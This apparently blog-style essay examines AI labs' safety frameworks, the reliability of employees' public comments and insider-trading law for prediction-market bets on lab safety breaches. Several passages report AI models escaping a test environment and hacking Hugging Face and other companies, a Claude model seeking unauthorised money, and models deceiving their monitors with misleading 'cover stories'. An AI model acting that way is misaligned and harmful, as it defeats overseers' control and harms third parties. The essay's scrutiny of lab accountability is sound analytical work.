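OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, as High risk for cybersecurity. Its framework called for safeguards against such a model going rogue, for example by deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which makes labs' safety frameworks binding and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

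OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, it said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

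Assuming the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on the meaning of the text and on the model's abilities:

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough to require the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| The safeguards are required only if both are present | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right on both points. Nathan Calvin of Encode disputed the first, saying the wording did not look ambiguous to him. On the second, OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

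OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, yet it treated the model as High anyway. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking that capability. OpenAI could answer that its substitute tests suggested this. But under Anthropic's May 2025 rule, which treats a model as above a threshold unless staff can show that it is well below, OpenAI might have had to add the safeguards.

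The timing also weakens OpenAI's defence, because it published its clarification of the unclear rule alongside the model that benefited from it. If OpenAI had published its reading before testing the model, it could not have known which reading would suit it.

None of this proves that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a very low floor because it lets labs write their own plans and change them as needed. OpenAI could therefore have amended the sentence before the release, so leaving it unchanged looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. Johnston's group also benefits from finding violations. Still, the case shows how much discretion a lab has when it writes a rule, interprets it and tests whether it applies.

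California's Attorney General could have provided an outside verdict, but in February a representative would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation since. If the state had found a violation, OpenAI could have faced millions of dollars in penalties.

### How a rule change removed a breach

Until February 2026, Anthropic would have breached its own framework if it had released a model that crossed a danger threshold, or trained it further, before the required safeguards were in place. The third version of the framework dropped that promise. In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin criticises the new version for abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk.

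Anthropic can still break its framework, for example by failing to publish a promised Risk Report. But proceeding while a safeguard is unfinished may no longer count as a violation, even if the danger is the same as before.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Lab X's next model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. If the lab has promised to pause in that case but would do so only half the time, the chance of a breach is 15%. If it drops the promise and always continues, the chance that it goes ahead without safeguards doubles to 30%, while the chance of a breach falls to zero. Anyone who judged Lab X by its compliance record would conclude that it had become safer.

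Even the old promise, in the May 2025 text, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Whether lowering the safeguards broke the promise could therefore depend on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals, and people at a lab may judge rivals too harshly.

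Anyone asking whether Anthropic broke "its framework" now also has to specify which one, because the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin considers this framework weaker and says it contains no binding rules on using models inside the company.

Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic has made many sacrifices for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and backing SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular. A good general argument for letting labs relax their rules is that they would otherwise never dare to write strict ones. Mowshowitz accepts this but thinks labs change their rules far too easily, especially when a release is pending. He expects a lab to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to respond to an obviously risky model that stays technically below the threshold.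 He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release have seemed good so far.

The change is weak evidence on whether Anthropic's verdicts are biased, because openly changing a rule is different from misjudging whether one has kept it. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it used a staff survey to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, so it knew that this was becoming harder to show. That difficulty gave it a motive to loosen the policy, but could also have convinced fair-minded people that the old policy was unworkable.

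### When a lab rules against itself

Some verdicts go against the lab's commercial interests. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It also paused some other model work. These delays could have been expensive because both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public soon, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted.

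OpenAI does not approve every model it builds. In September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. In July its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two critics, Johnston and Calvin, told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to have reached Critical. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. Caution can therefore serve a lab's interests too, at least when its staff and the public are paying attention.

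Anthropic has also published findings that hurt it. In its August report it raised its estimate of misalignment risk. It also disclosed that for 11 months, until April 2026, it had run 133 million contractor chats without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. If anyone at Anthropic had certified during those months that the filters covered all use of its models, they would have been wrong, perhaps in good faith. A candid lab can still issue unreliable verdicts, because the people who sign them may not know what has failed.

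A few decisions against a lab's own interests also cannot show how often it is too lenient. A lab that rejected only its worst models and approved every borderline case would still produce announcements like OpenAI's. To detect leniency, outsiders would need to see the borderline cases. When examiners are lenient, scores cluster just above the pass mark, and outsiders could look for the same pattern at labs if they published every model's results and the standard set for it beforehand. If 19 of 20 models within a point of the mark had passed, that would be strong evidence of leniency.

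OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company says its requirements have become stricter, but it was also rewriting its framework that summer because, it said, most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Outsiders cannot tell from the release alone how much the model had improved and how much the standard had changed.

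## How far can readers trust employees' public comments on their lab?

Many employees comment publicly on their lab, and they could clear up much of this uncertainty by posting what they know. But readers see only the comments that employees were free to make and wanted to make.

Confidentiality keeps a good deal out of employees' public comments, because test results and incident reports belong to the company. Some employees also show drafts to their employer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, shared a post about his move to Anthropic with the company's communications staff before publishing it. He told readers this and said he spoke only for himself, but readers of most posts can't tell whether anyone reviewed them. Fear of losing their jobs and loyalty to colleagues discourage employees from criticism more than from praise. Employees then choose which of the remaining facts to mention.

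An employee's post can mislead readers even if every word is true. Suppose an engineer knows ten facts about Lab X's safety record, of which eight are favourable if the record is good and five if it is bad. The engineer posts three facts, all favourable. If the engineer picked them at random, this would happen 47% of the time with a good record and 8% of the time with a bad one, so a reader who initially thought a good record was 50% likely should now think it 85% likely. But if the engineer would never post an unfavourable fact, the post would contain three favourable facts whether the record was good or bad, and the reader should stay at 50%.

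In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sceptical readers can undo this kind of selection by assuming the worst about whatever a speaker leaves out. That works only if readers know that the speaker had the information and was free to share it. An engineer who doesn't mention a failed test may be hiding it, forbidden to discuss it, or unaware of it. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's August risk report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of any employee's post have to make a similar assumption.

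### What employees may say

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he hadn't known about the threat and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within days, OpenAI released former staff from the non-disparagement terms, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would drop the terms from its standard exit papers.

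Anthropic had used such terms too, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in a July 2024 online exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. McCandlish said the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Terms like these distort what outsiders hear even if the company never enforces them. Suppose 100 people leave Lab X, 30 of them with serious criticisms, and a fifth of each group would normally speak out. Readers would hear from 6 critics and 14 supporters. If the agreement silences five of those critics, readers will hear from one critic and 14 supporters, and the secrecy clause will stop anyone from explaining why.

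In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to abandon agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. California's SB 53 made part of this law. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

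SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff if they report illegal conduct to the government. Neither law gives employees a right to post about an incident on social media or describe it to a journalist, so SB 53 may give regulators better information without changing much of what the public reads.

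At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees and stop companies from making people sign away their rights. It doesn't appear to have become law by October 2026, when members of Congress were still discussing rival drafts of a wider AI safety law. Anthropic wrote one of these drafts, and it leaked. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino says it would override some state AI laws but let states keep their own whistleblower laws.

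### Comparing incidents at two labs

In late August 2026, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, posted a comparison of safety incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Samuel Albanie replied by asking for prediction markets, "ideally set up by someone who doesn't work at a lab".

That condition makes sense because an employee of either company could have made a favourable comparison using only true statements. An Anthropic employee could have compared the damage. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's models hacked other companies and compromised customer data, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. One Claude model tried to access money without permission, but the harm from Anthropic's incidents seems to have been smaller. An OpenAI employee could have pointed to how quickly the incidents were detected. OpenAI took several days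 to notice that its models had escaped, whereas Anthropic took about three months to find an incident from April and about seven to find one from January.

Even a fair comparison might be weak evidence of which lab is more careful. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team that August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he agrees that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack but thinks "that's partly a matter of luck". With so few incidents, luck could easily explain the difference. If two equally careful labs had five serious incidents between them, there would be a 38% chance that one lab had at least four.

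On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like the one OpenAI had just announced. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. If the pause began soon after those incidents, it had already started when Anthropic made its argument. The two pauses may have been different enough for the argument to be sound. But readers who compared the labs in mid-August by asking which had paused would probably have got the wrong answer, and an employee who knew about Anthropic's pause may not have been free to correct them.

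Albanie's markets would help because they cover incidents that haven't happened yet, which nobody can pick to suit an argument. An outsider would also choose the measure. But in a market on reported incidents, a lab that searched less hard for them would still look safer.

### Two lists about Anthropic

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode posted nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was living up to its image. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered at length. Mowshowitz summarises the exchange:

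| Calvin's points | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research | These are ordinary business and came before the industry's call to slow down |
| Dropping the promise to pause; adding a weaker compliance framework | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the leaked draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

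Amodei then gave his own list of things that had helped safety at a cost to the business. Besides SB 53 and the Mythos delay, the list included strict biological safeguards, a clash with the US defence department, support for export controls and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these "far outweigh" Calvin's items.

A reader could accept every item on both lists and still not know what to conclude, because Calvin and Amodei each looked for examples that supported their case, as people in an argument do. Calvin picked actions that sped up AI or loosened a constraint, and Amodei picked actions that cost Anthropic money. Calvin's nine points leave out the 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic ran without its biological weapons filters, although these would have counted directly against the safeguards on Amodei's list.

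Sacrifices for safety are better evidence that a company cares about it than friendly words are, because a company that didn't care would be less willing to make them. But Anthropic's sacrifices may be smaller than they look, because it markets itself to customers and recruits as the careful lab and so gets back some of what it gives up by being careful. Mowshowitz thinks the sacrifices were substantial but that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

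Amodei's concessions are also worth something, though less than they might seem. Anthropic had already retreated from the letter to Congress, and the draft bill had already drawn wide criticism. One critic, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than before. Admitting a mistake that everyone has seen is easy, so an admission would be more informative if it revealed one that readers hadn't known about.

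Readers can't use either list to answer the narrower question of whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Someone would have to write down every promise first and then check each one, including the dull ones neither side would bother to mention.

### Named defence and anonymous alarm

A month after Amodei and Cimino defended Anthropic under their own names, anonymous sources made much more worrying claims. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, they said, the models were difficult or even impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable,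 while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

"Many" gives little indication of what share of the staff was worried. Two dozen people would be about half a percent of a combined staff of 5,000, and a persistent reporter could find that many worried people whether 5% or 50% of the staff shared their concern. The sources may not all have been employees, and some may have been trying to win an internal argument about whether to keep training.

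Readers also have good reasons to take the report seriously. More than two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled researcher, and the companies did not dispute the main claim in their quoted replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

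An employee who praises their lab risks little by giving their name, but one who reveals that an unreleased model deceives its monitors could lose their job. Readers often trust named sources more, which is sensible when critics and supporters are equally free to give their names. But because critics at a lab risk more, ignoring anonymous comments would remove much of the criticism and leave nearly all the praise. Readers can judge anonymous comments by whether the journalist spoke to people on different teams and whether the comments include details specific enough to be proved wrong.

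### Speaking against one's own interest

Courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of a statement that would have damaged the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely invent such things about themselves. Some lab employees have made roughly similar comments under their own names. Replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that the most senior staff were the most concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

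These comments are probably sincere. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger believes the figure and was working on the problem long before there was money in it. It is less clear how far the comments went against the speakers' interests. Fear of AI is a respectable opinion at Anthropic, whose chief executive has voiced it many times. Warnings about powerful AI also advertise the power of the company's products and may help it shape regulation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), ABC News asks what the companies stand to gain from such warnings.

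How much such a comment could hurt the lab depends on what it is about. "AI could kill everyone" is a claim about a whole industry. "We have no plan for aligning superintelligence", which Hubinger also said in substance, is about the speaker's own employer and is more awkward for it. "We skipped a required test in May" would be more awkward still and could expose the company to penalties under SB 53. Neither Hubinger nor Marks said anything like that. Their comments are good evidence that senior safety staff are frightened, but readers can infer almost nothing from them about whether Anthropic follows its safety framework.

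Joint letters make speaking out less risky because each signer is one of many. In July 2026, staff at several labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for government help in developing tools to "deliberately pace" AI development (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). A copy of the signature list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 1,134 names on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300.

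Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed the letter, so for most employees, signing meant agreeing with their bosses. The signers also included recruiters and sales staff, who may know little more about model safety than outsiders do. The letter is strong evidence that concern about the speed of AI is widespread inside the labs, but weak evidence about any one lab's conduct, since signing it meant neither accusing anyone nor committing to stop. Axios called "pacing" an anodyne term.

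Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. If that many wouldn't put their names to a mild statement that their executives had endorsed, many more would presumably keep quiet about a specific failure.

### Welcome the comments or discount them?

The best argument for welcoming insiders' comments is that they contain information nobody else can supply. Outsiders could not have known that senior staff at Anthropic were more worried than junior ones. Insiders can also correct mistakes. Cimino, for example, explained that his company had taken its draft bill's much-criticised risk threshold from California law, a claim anyone can check. A named comment stays on the record, so critics can quote it back if it turns out to be wrong. If readers dismissed everything employees said, staff would have less reason to speak candidly, and the public would have to rely on press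 releases and leaks.

One argument for discounting employees' public comments is that readers don't know what was left out. Employees also may not know how far their own views have drifted, as Zarkesh realised only after leaving Anthropic. A lab also benefits from popular employees whose posts seem personal, because it doesn't have to answer for what they say. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes Roon, an OpenAI researcher with a large following, as an "extremely-unofficial company representative". But Roon seemed alarmed by OpenAI's own incident in that discussion, so such employees don't always reassure people.

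Neither argument justifies treating all comments alike. Readers can weigh a comment by how much more likely the employee would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Lab X has secretly broken its framework. A communications officer then posts that the lab takes its commitments seriously and has kept them. The probability of this post was 0.95 if there had been no breach and 0.90 if there had been one, since the officer might not have known about it. The reader's estimate of the chance of a breach should fall only to 9.5%.

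Now suppose an engineer posts that they ran the required tests themselves, gives the dates, and mentions that one test finished two days late. If an engineer would post this with probability 0.30 without a breach and 0.02 with one, the estimate falls below 1%. The numbers are invented, but several features of the engineer's post justify the larger change:

- The engineer did the work and isn't repeating what colleagues said.
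- The dates are specific enough for an evaluator or regulator to prove them wrong.
- The late test is unfavourable, and readers didn't already know about it.

It would also help if the engineer said whether the company had reviewed the post and whether they own shares in the company, although disclosing an interest can have side effects. Someone who has criticised their lab before, and whose account was later confirmed, has shown that they are able and willing to report bad news. Seniority is harder to interpret because senior people know more but also have more equity and a bigger part in the decisions they are defending.

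General verdicts deserve the least weight. An employee who writes that their lab is the most responsible in the industry is probably sincere, but staff at a rival lab may be just as sincere in saying the same about theirs.

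## Which insider-trading rules carry over?

Insider-trading law covers the misuse of confidential information but barely addresses bias. An employee who bets on their lab's unpublished breach report may be committing fraud, while one who posts an over-optimistic comment about the lab rarely breaks a law.

### Two kinds of insider trading

No US statute defines insider trading. Courts have developed the offence mostly from Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942 as a general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities. They recognise two versions of the offence.

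Under the classical theory, insiders commit fraud if they trade their own company's shares using material non-public information without disclosing it, because they owe a duty to the shareholders on the other side of the trade. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents at his job and bought their shares, because he owed no such duty to the sellers.

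The misappropriation theory treats the source of the information as the victim. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer made more than $4.3 million after learning that his firm's client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he deceived his firm and its client by secretly trading on their information. The Court added that someone who tells the source about a planned trade does not deceive it, so does not commit this kind of fraud.

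The misappropriation theory fits better because a bet on Lab X is not a share purchase and the trader on the other side is a stranger. It applies to prediction markets through Rule 180.1, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) modelled on Rule 10b-5. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that the rule bars anyone from "intentionally or recklessly" using a scheme to defraud in connection with a swap, a commodity sale or a futures contract.

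The statute behind Rule 180.1 also stops the CFTC from imposing a general duty on traders to tell each other what they know. An oil company can therefore trade on knowledge of its own wells. By the same reasoning, Lab X could arguably bet on its own breach report, or let its staff do so, without misappropriating information. An exchange's rules might still forbid such bets.

### Two engineers at Lab X

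Suppose one engineer has read the draft breach report and buys Yes. Another has heard nothing, trusts the lab too much, and buys No.

| What the government must show | The engineer who read the draft | The engineer who trusts the lab |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of confidence to the source | Yes, through the employment contract | Yes |
| Material non-public information | Yes: it raises a 20% chance to about 90% | No |
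| Use of it to trade a contract the rule covers | Probably, if the contract is a swap | No, since there is no secret to use |
| Deception of the source | Yes, unless the lab agreed to the trade | No |
| Intent or recklessness | Hard to deny | No: a sincere mistake is not enough |

The second engineer may mislead more people than the first, because a loyal employee's purchase pushes the price in the wrong direction, but the second engineer has taken nothing from anyone.

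Senior staff have less freedom, at least if investors rely on what they say. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker omits facts that undercut it. A chief executive who calls a breach unlikely without disclosing a draft report that suggests otherwise could be liable for the omission.

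Many real cases would fall between those of the two engineers. An employee may have noticed that lawyers keep visiting the safety team, without knowing why. An SEC rule generally treats a securities trade as based on inside information if the trader was aware of the information, even if they would have made the trade without it. Prosecutors would struggle to prove much from the visits, but an honest employee would also find it hard to know whether they were free to bet.

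### What the CFTC has done

On 25 February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory about two cases of insider trading and fraud that Kalshi had already handled internally. According to Dechert, the division warned that the CFTC can pursue such trades itself, including trades on confidential information misappropriated in breach of a duty to its source. In March, CFTC staff reminded exchanges of their duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, and the agency asked for public comments on subjects including insider trading in event contracts.

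The rule the CFTC proposed on 10 June covers which contracts exchanges may list and does not govern when employees may trade. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the rule's public-interest test applies to contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Risks of leaks and insider trading, and unclear resolution criteria, would count against a contract.

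A contract on a model's launch date, like those in the OpenAI trades, would normally fall outside all those categories. The Lab X question is harder to classify, because a breach may be illegal in California and the CFTC says it would "likely" reject contracts on unlawful activity. But under the proposal, a contract involves an activity only if something in that activity determines the payout, and the Lab X question pays out when the lab publishes a statement, which is legal.

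Exchanges have also tightened their rules. In March, Polymarket banned trades based on insider tips and trades by people with the authority to affect an outcome, KEYT reported. An engineer who traded on their own knowledge of the draft might argue that nobody had tipped them off, but they would still have breached their employer's confidence.

### A soldier, a Google engineer and an auditor

Two people face criminal charges over bets on prediction markets, and a third is reportedly about to.

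A grand jury indicted **Gannon Van Dyke**, a US Army special forces soldier, in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that he helped plan the secret raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and used what he knew to place 13 bets on Polymarket. He allegedly staked about $34,000 and won more than $400,000. The charges are unlawful use of government information for personal gain, theft of that information, commodities fraud, wire fraud and making an unlawful monetary transaction. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. The CFTC has also brought a civil case against him.

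Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the bets were "gambling, not hedging" and that nobody was defrauded. One of them asked whom Van Dyke would repay (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026). Prosecutors answered that he had profited from information he had promised to keep confidential, and that this theory of crime "is not new" (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026). Under the misappropriation theory, the victim is the government, whether or not anyone can identify the losing bettors.

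In the week before the trial, the defence also argued that prosecutors could not link the alleged crimes to New York, where they had brought the case (ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026)). Jury selection began on 7 December (ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026)).

Michele Spagnuolo's case is closer to the Lab X engineer's. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo, then a security engineer at Google, looked up confidential data on the company's "Year in Search" list and bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. One winning bet was that the singer d4vd would be the year's most-searched person, which market prices implied was almost impossible. He allegedly made about $1.2 million.

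Prosecutors charged him in May with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day. A judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, and he did not enter a plea at that first hearing, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). His lawyers have since told the court they are considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*.

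The Wall Street Journal reported in August that US authorities were investigating a KPMG employee over trading ahead of a company's earnings. In September it reported that 19 linked Polymarket accounts had won 41 of 42 bets on the earnings of companies KPMG audits, making about $22,000. InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), which relayed the September story, reported that the authorities were preparing charges against a KPMG employee. KPMG said it does not tolerate trading on clients' confidential information.

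The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), an automated digest of press coverage, found no report connecting the employee to the accounts, and no charges as of 13 September. It also cites the data company Bitquery, which found that the same traders won 11 of 15 bets about companies audited by other big firms, close to the 11.3 wins implied by the prices they paid. If the 42 KPMG bets had also been fairly priced, at about 75 cents, and independent, the chance of winning at least 41 would have been roughly 1 in 12,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but this doesn't identify the trader. Bitquery also counted only 21 KPMG markets and 19 wins, and nobody has reconciled that count with the 42-bet tally.

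### Why a breach report may be harder to protect than a launch date

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so prosecutors must show that a stolen secret counts as property. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, because the jury might have convicted him over information that had no commercial value to the company. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) observes that the complaint against Spagnuolo seems written to address this problem. The complaint alleges that the search list was valuable because its coordinated release attracted users, press coverage and advertisers.

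A lab could easily make the same argument about a launch date. A draft breach report is different, since the lab does not sell it and may wish it did not exist. Prosecutors could argue that controlling when bad news comes out has commercial value, but a defendant could reasonably dispute this. Wire-fraud law may therefore protect a lab's marketing plans more securely than information about its safety failures.

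### The dispute over swaps

Rule 180.1 fits these cases more naturally, but the government has usually applied it to prediction markets by treating their contracts as swaps. The statutory definition of a swap includes a contract that pays out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Almost any event has some economic consequence, so a broad reading would cover nearly every bet. A narrow reading could leave the CFTC without power over many of them.

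Van Dyke's lawyers proposed reading "swap" narrowly, to require a direct connection to an economic outcome. Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. She also said that the core of the alleged crime was a government official's use of classified information, and that "the swap is just part of it". The question was left for the trial, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). Noah Solowiejczyk, a former federal prosecutor quoted by the law firm McKool Smith, had predicted that the definition would matter most when the judge instructed the jury.

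Other courts are considering the same question because several states want to regulate sports contracts as gambling. The CFTC argues that it has exclusive authority over swaps on registered exchanges. *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that judges on the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court seemed sceptical that sports contracts are swaps. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin refused to block the state's enforcement actions, finding that the CFTC had not shown it was likely to win.

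A ruling that football bets are not swaps would not settle whether the Lab X contract is one. A breach report could drive away a lab's customers, lead to penalties and lower the value of its shares, so the economic consequence is much more direct than in either criminal case. If the event directly affects the finances of a single company that issues securities, the contract might count as a "security-based swap", which would bring it under the SEC and Rule 10b-5.

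### What companies forbid

Google said that using its confidential information to place bets is "a serious breach of our policies". OpenAI has a similar rule, under which it dismissed an employee. Both rules depend on whether the employee used a secret. Financial firms tend to add restrictions that are easier to check, and a lab could copy them:

| Rule | What it would mean at Lab X | Main weakness |
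|---|---|---|
| No use of confidential information | Staff may bet if they know no secrets | Employees judge their own knowledge |
| Restricted list | No staff may bet on markets about the lab | It also excludes honest, harmless bets |
| Pre-clearance | Staff ask permission before each bet | A refusal hints that something is wrong |
| Blackout period | No bets in the weeks before certain announcements | An unexpected blackout is itself a leak |
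| Account disclosure | Staff declare their accounts and crypto wallets | Opening another wallet is easy |

A second problem with pre-clearance is that an employee whose lab knowingly approved the bet would have a strong defence, because the misappropriation theory depends on deceiving the source of the information. A lab could approve purchases of No and refuse purchases of Yes, so that the market reflected only its staff's reassuring beliefs.

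A permanent restricted list avoids most of this because it applies whether or not there has been a breach. KPMG's *Evolving risk* recommended such lists to other firms, along with training and limits based on an employee's role. Limits by role would probably work less well at a lab. Google said Spagnuolo had found the material with a tool available to every employee, so restricting only senior staff or the search team would not have covered him.

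His case has prompted law firms to advise companies on prediction markets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026) advises companies outside finance to write rules on event contracts. Debevoise suggests defining confidential information broadly enough to include product launches and cybersecurity incidents, and logging who opens it. A lab would want to add safety test results and any decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would also have to exempt legally protected whistleblowing, since such a broad definition could deter people from reporting a danger.

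### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Rule 10b-5 already applied to its private shares, but employees of a private company have few chances to sell and no daily market price. Once the shares are listed, an employee who learns of a serious safety failure could profit far more by selling shares or buying options than by betting in a market with eight forecasters. The classical theory of insider trading directly covers those trades, so the law on them is much clearer than the law on event contracts.

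Once a company is listed, its directors and executive officers must also report most trades in its shares within two business days, and may not sell those shares short (bet on a fall). The company must say in its annual report whether it has an insider-trading policy, and file a copy if it does. This requirement covers only trading in the company's own securities, so a policy could satisfy it without mentioning prediction markets. New listings also usually come with a lock-up, often about six months, during which staff cannot sell. During that time, a worried employee may be more tempted to bet against the company in other ways.

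For employees who speak in public, the main new rule is Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which bars a company from giving material news to selected investors or market professionals before everyone else. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate, or promptly, normally within 24 hours, if it is accidental.

The rule covers directors, executives, press and investor-relations officers, and other staff who regularly talk to investors. A finance chief who privately told a fund manager "I'm at 90% on the breach question" could break it. An engineer who said the same thing to a friend would normally fall outside it because the company had not authorised the engineer to speak. The engineer might still be liable for passing on a tip. The rule does not usually cover conversations with journalists.

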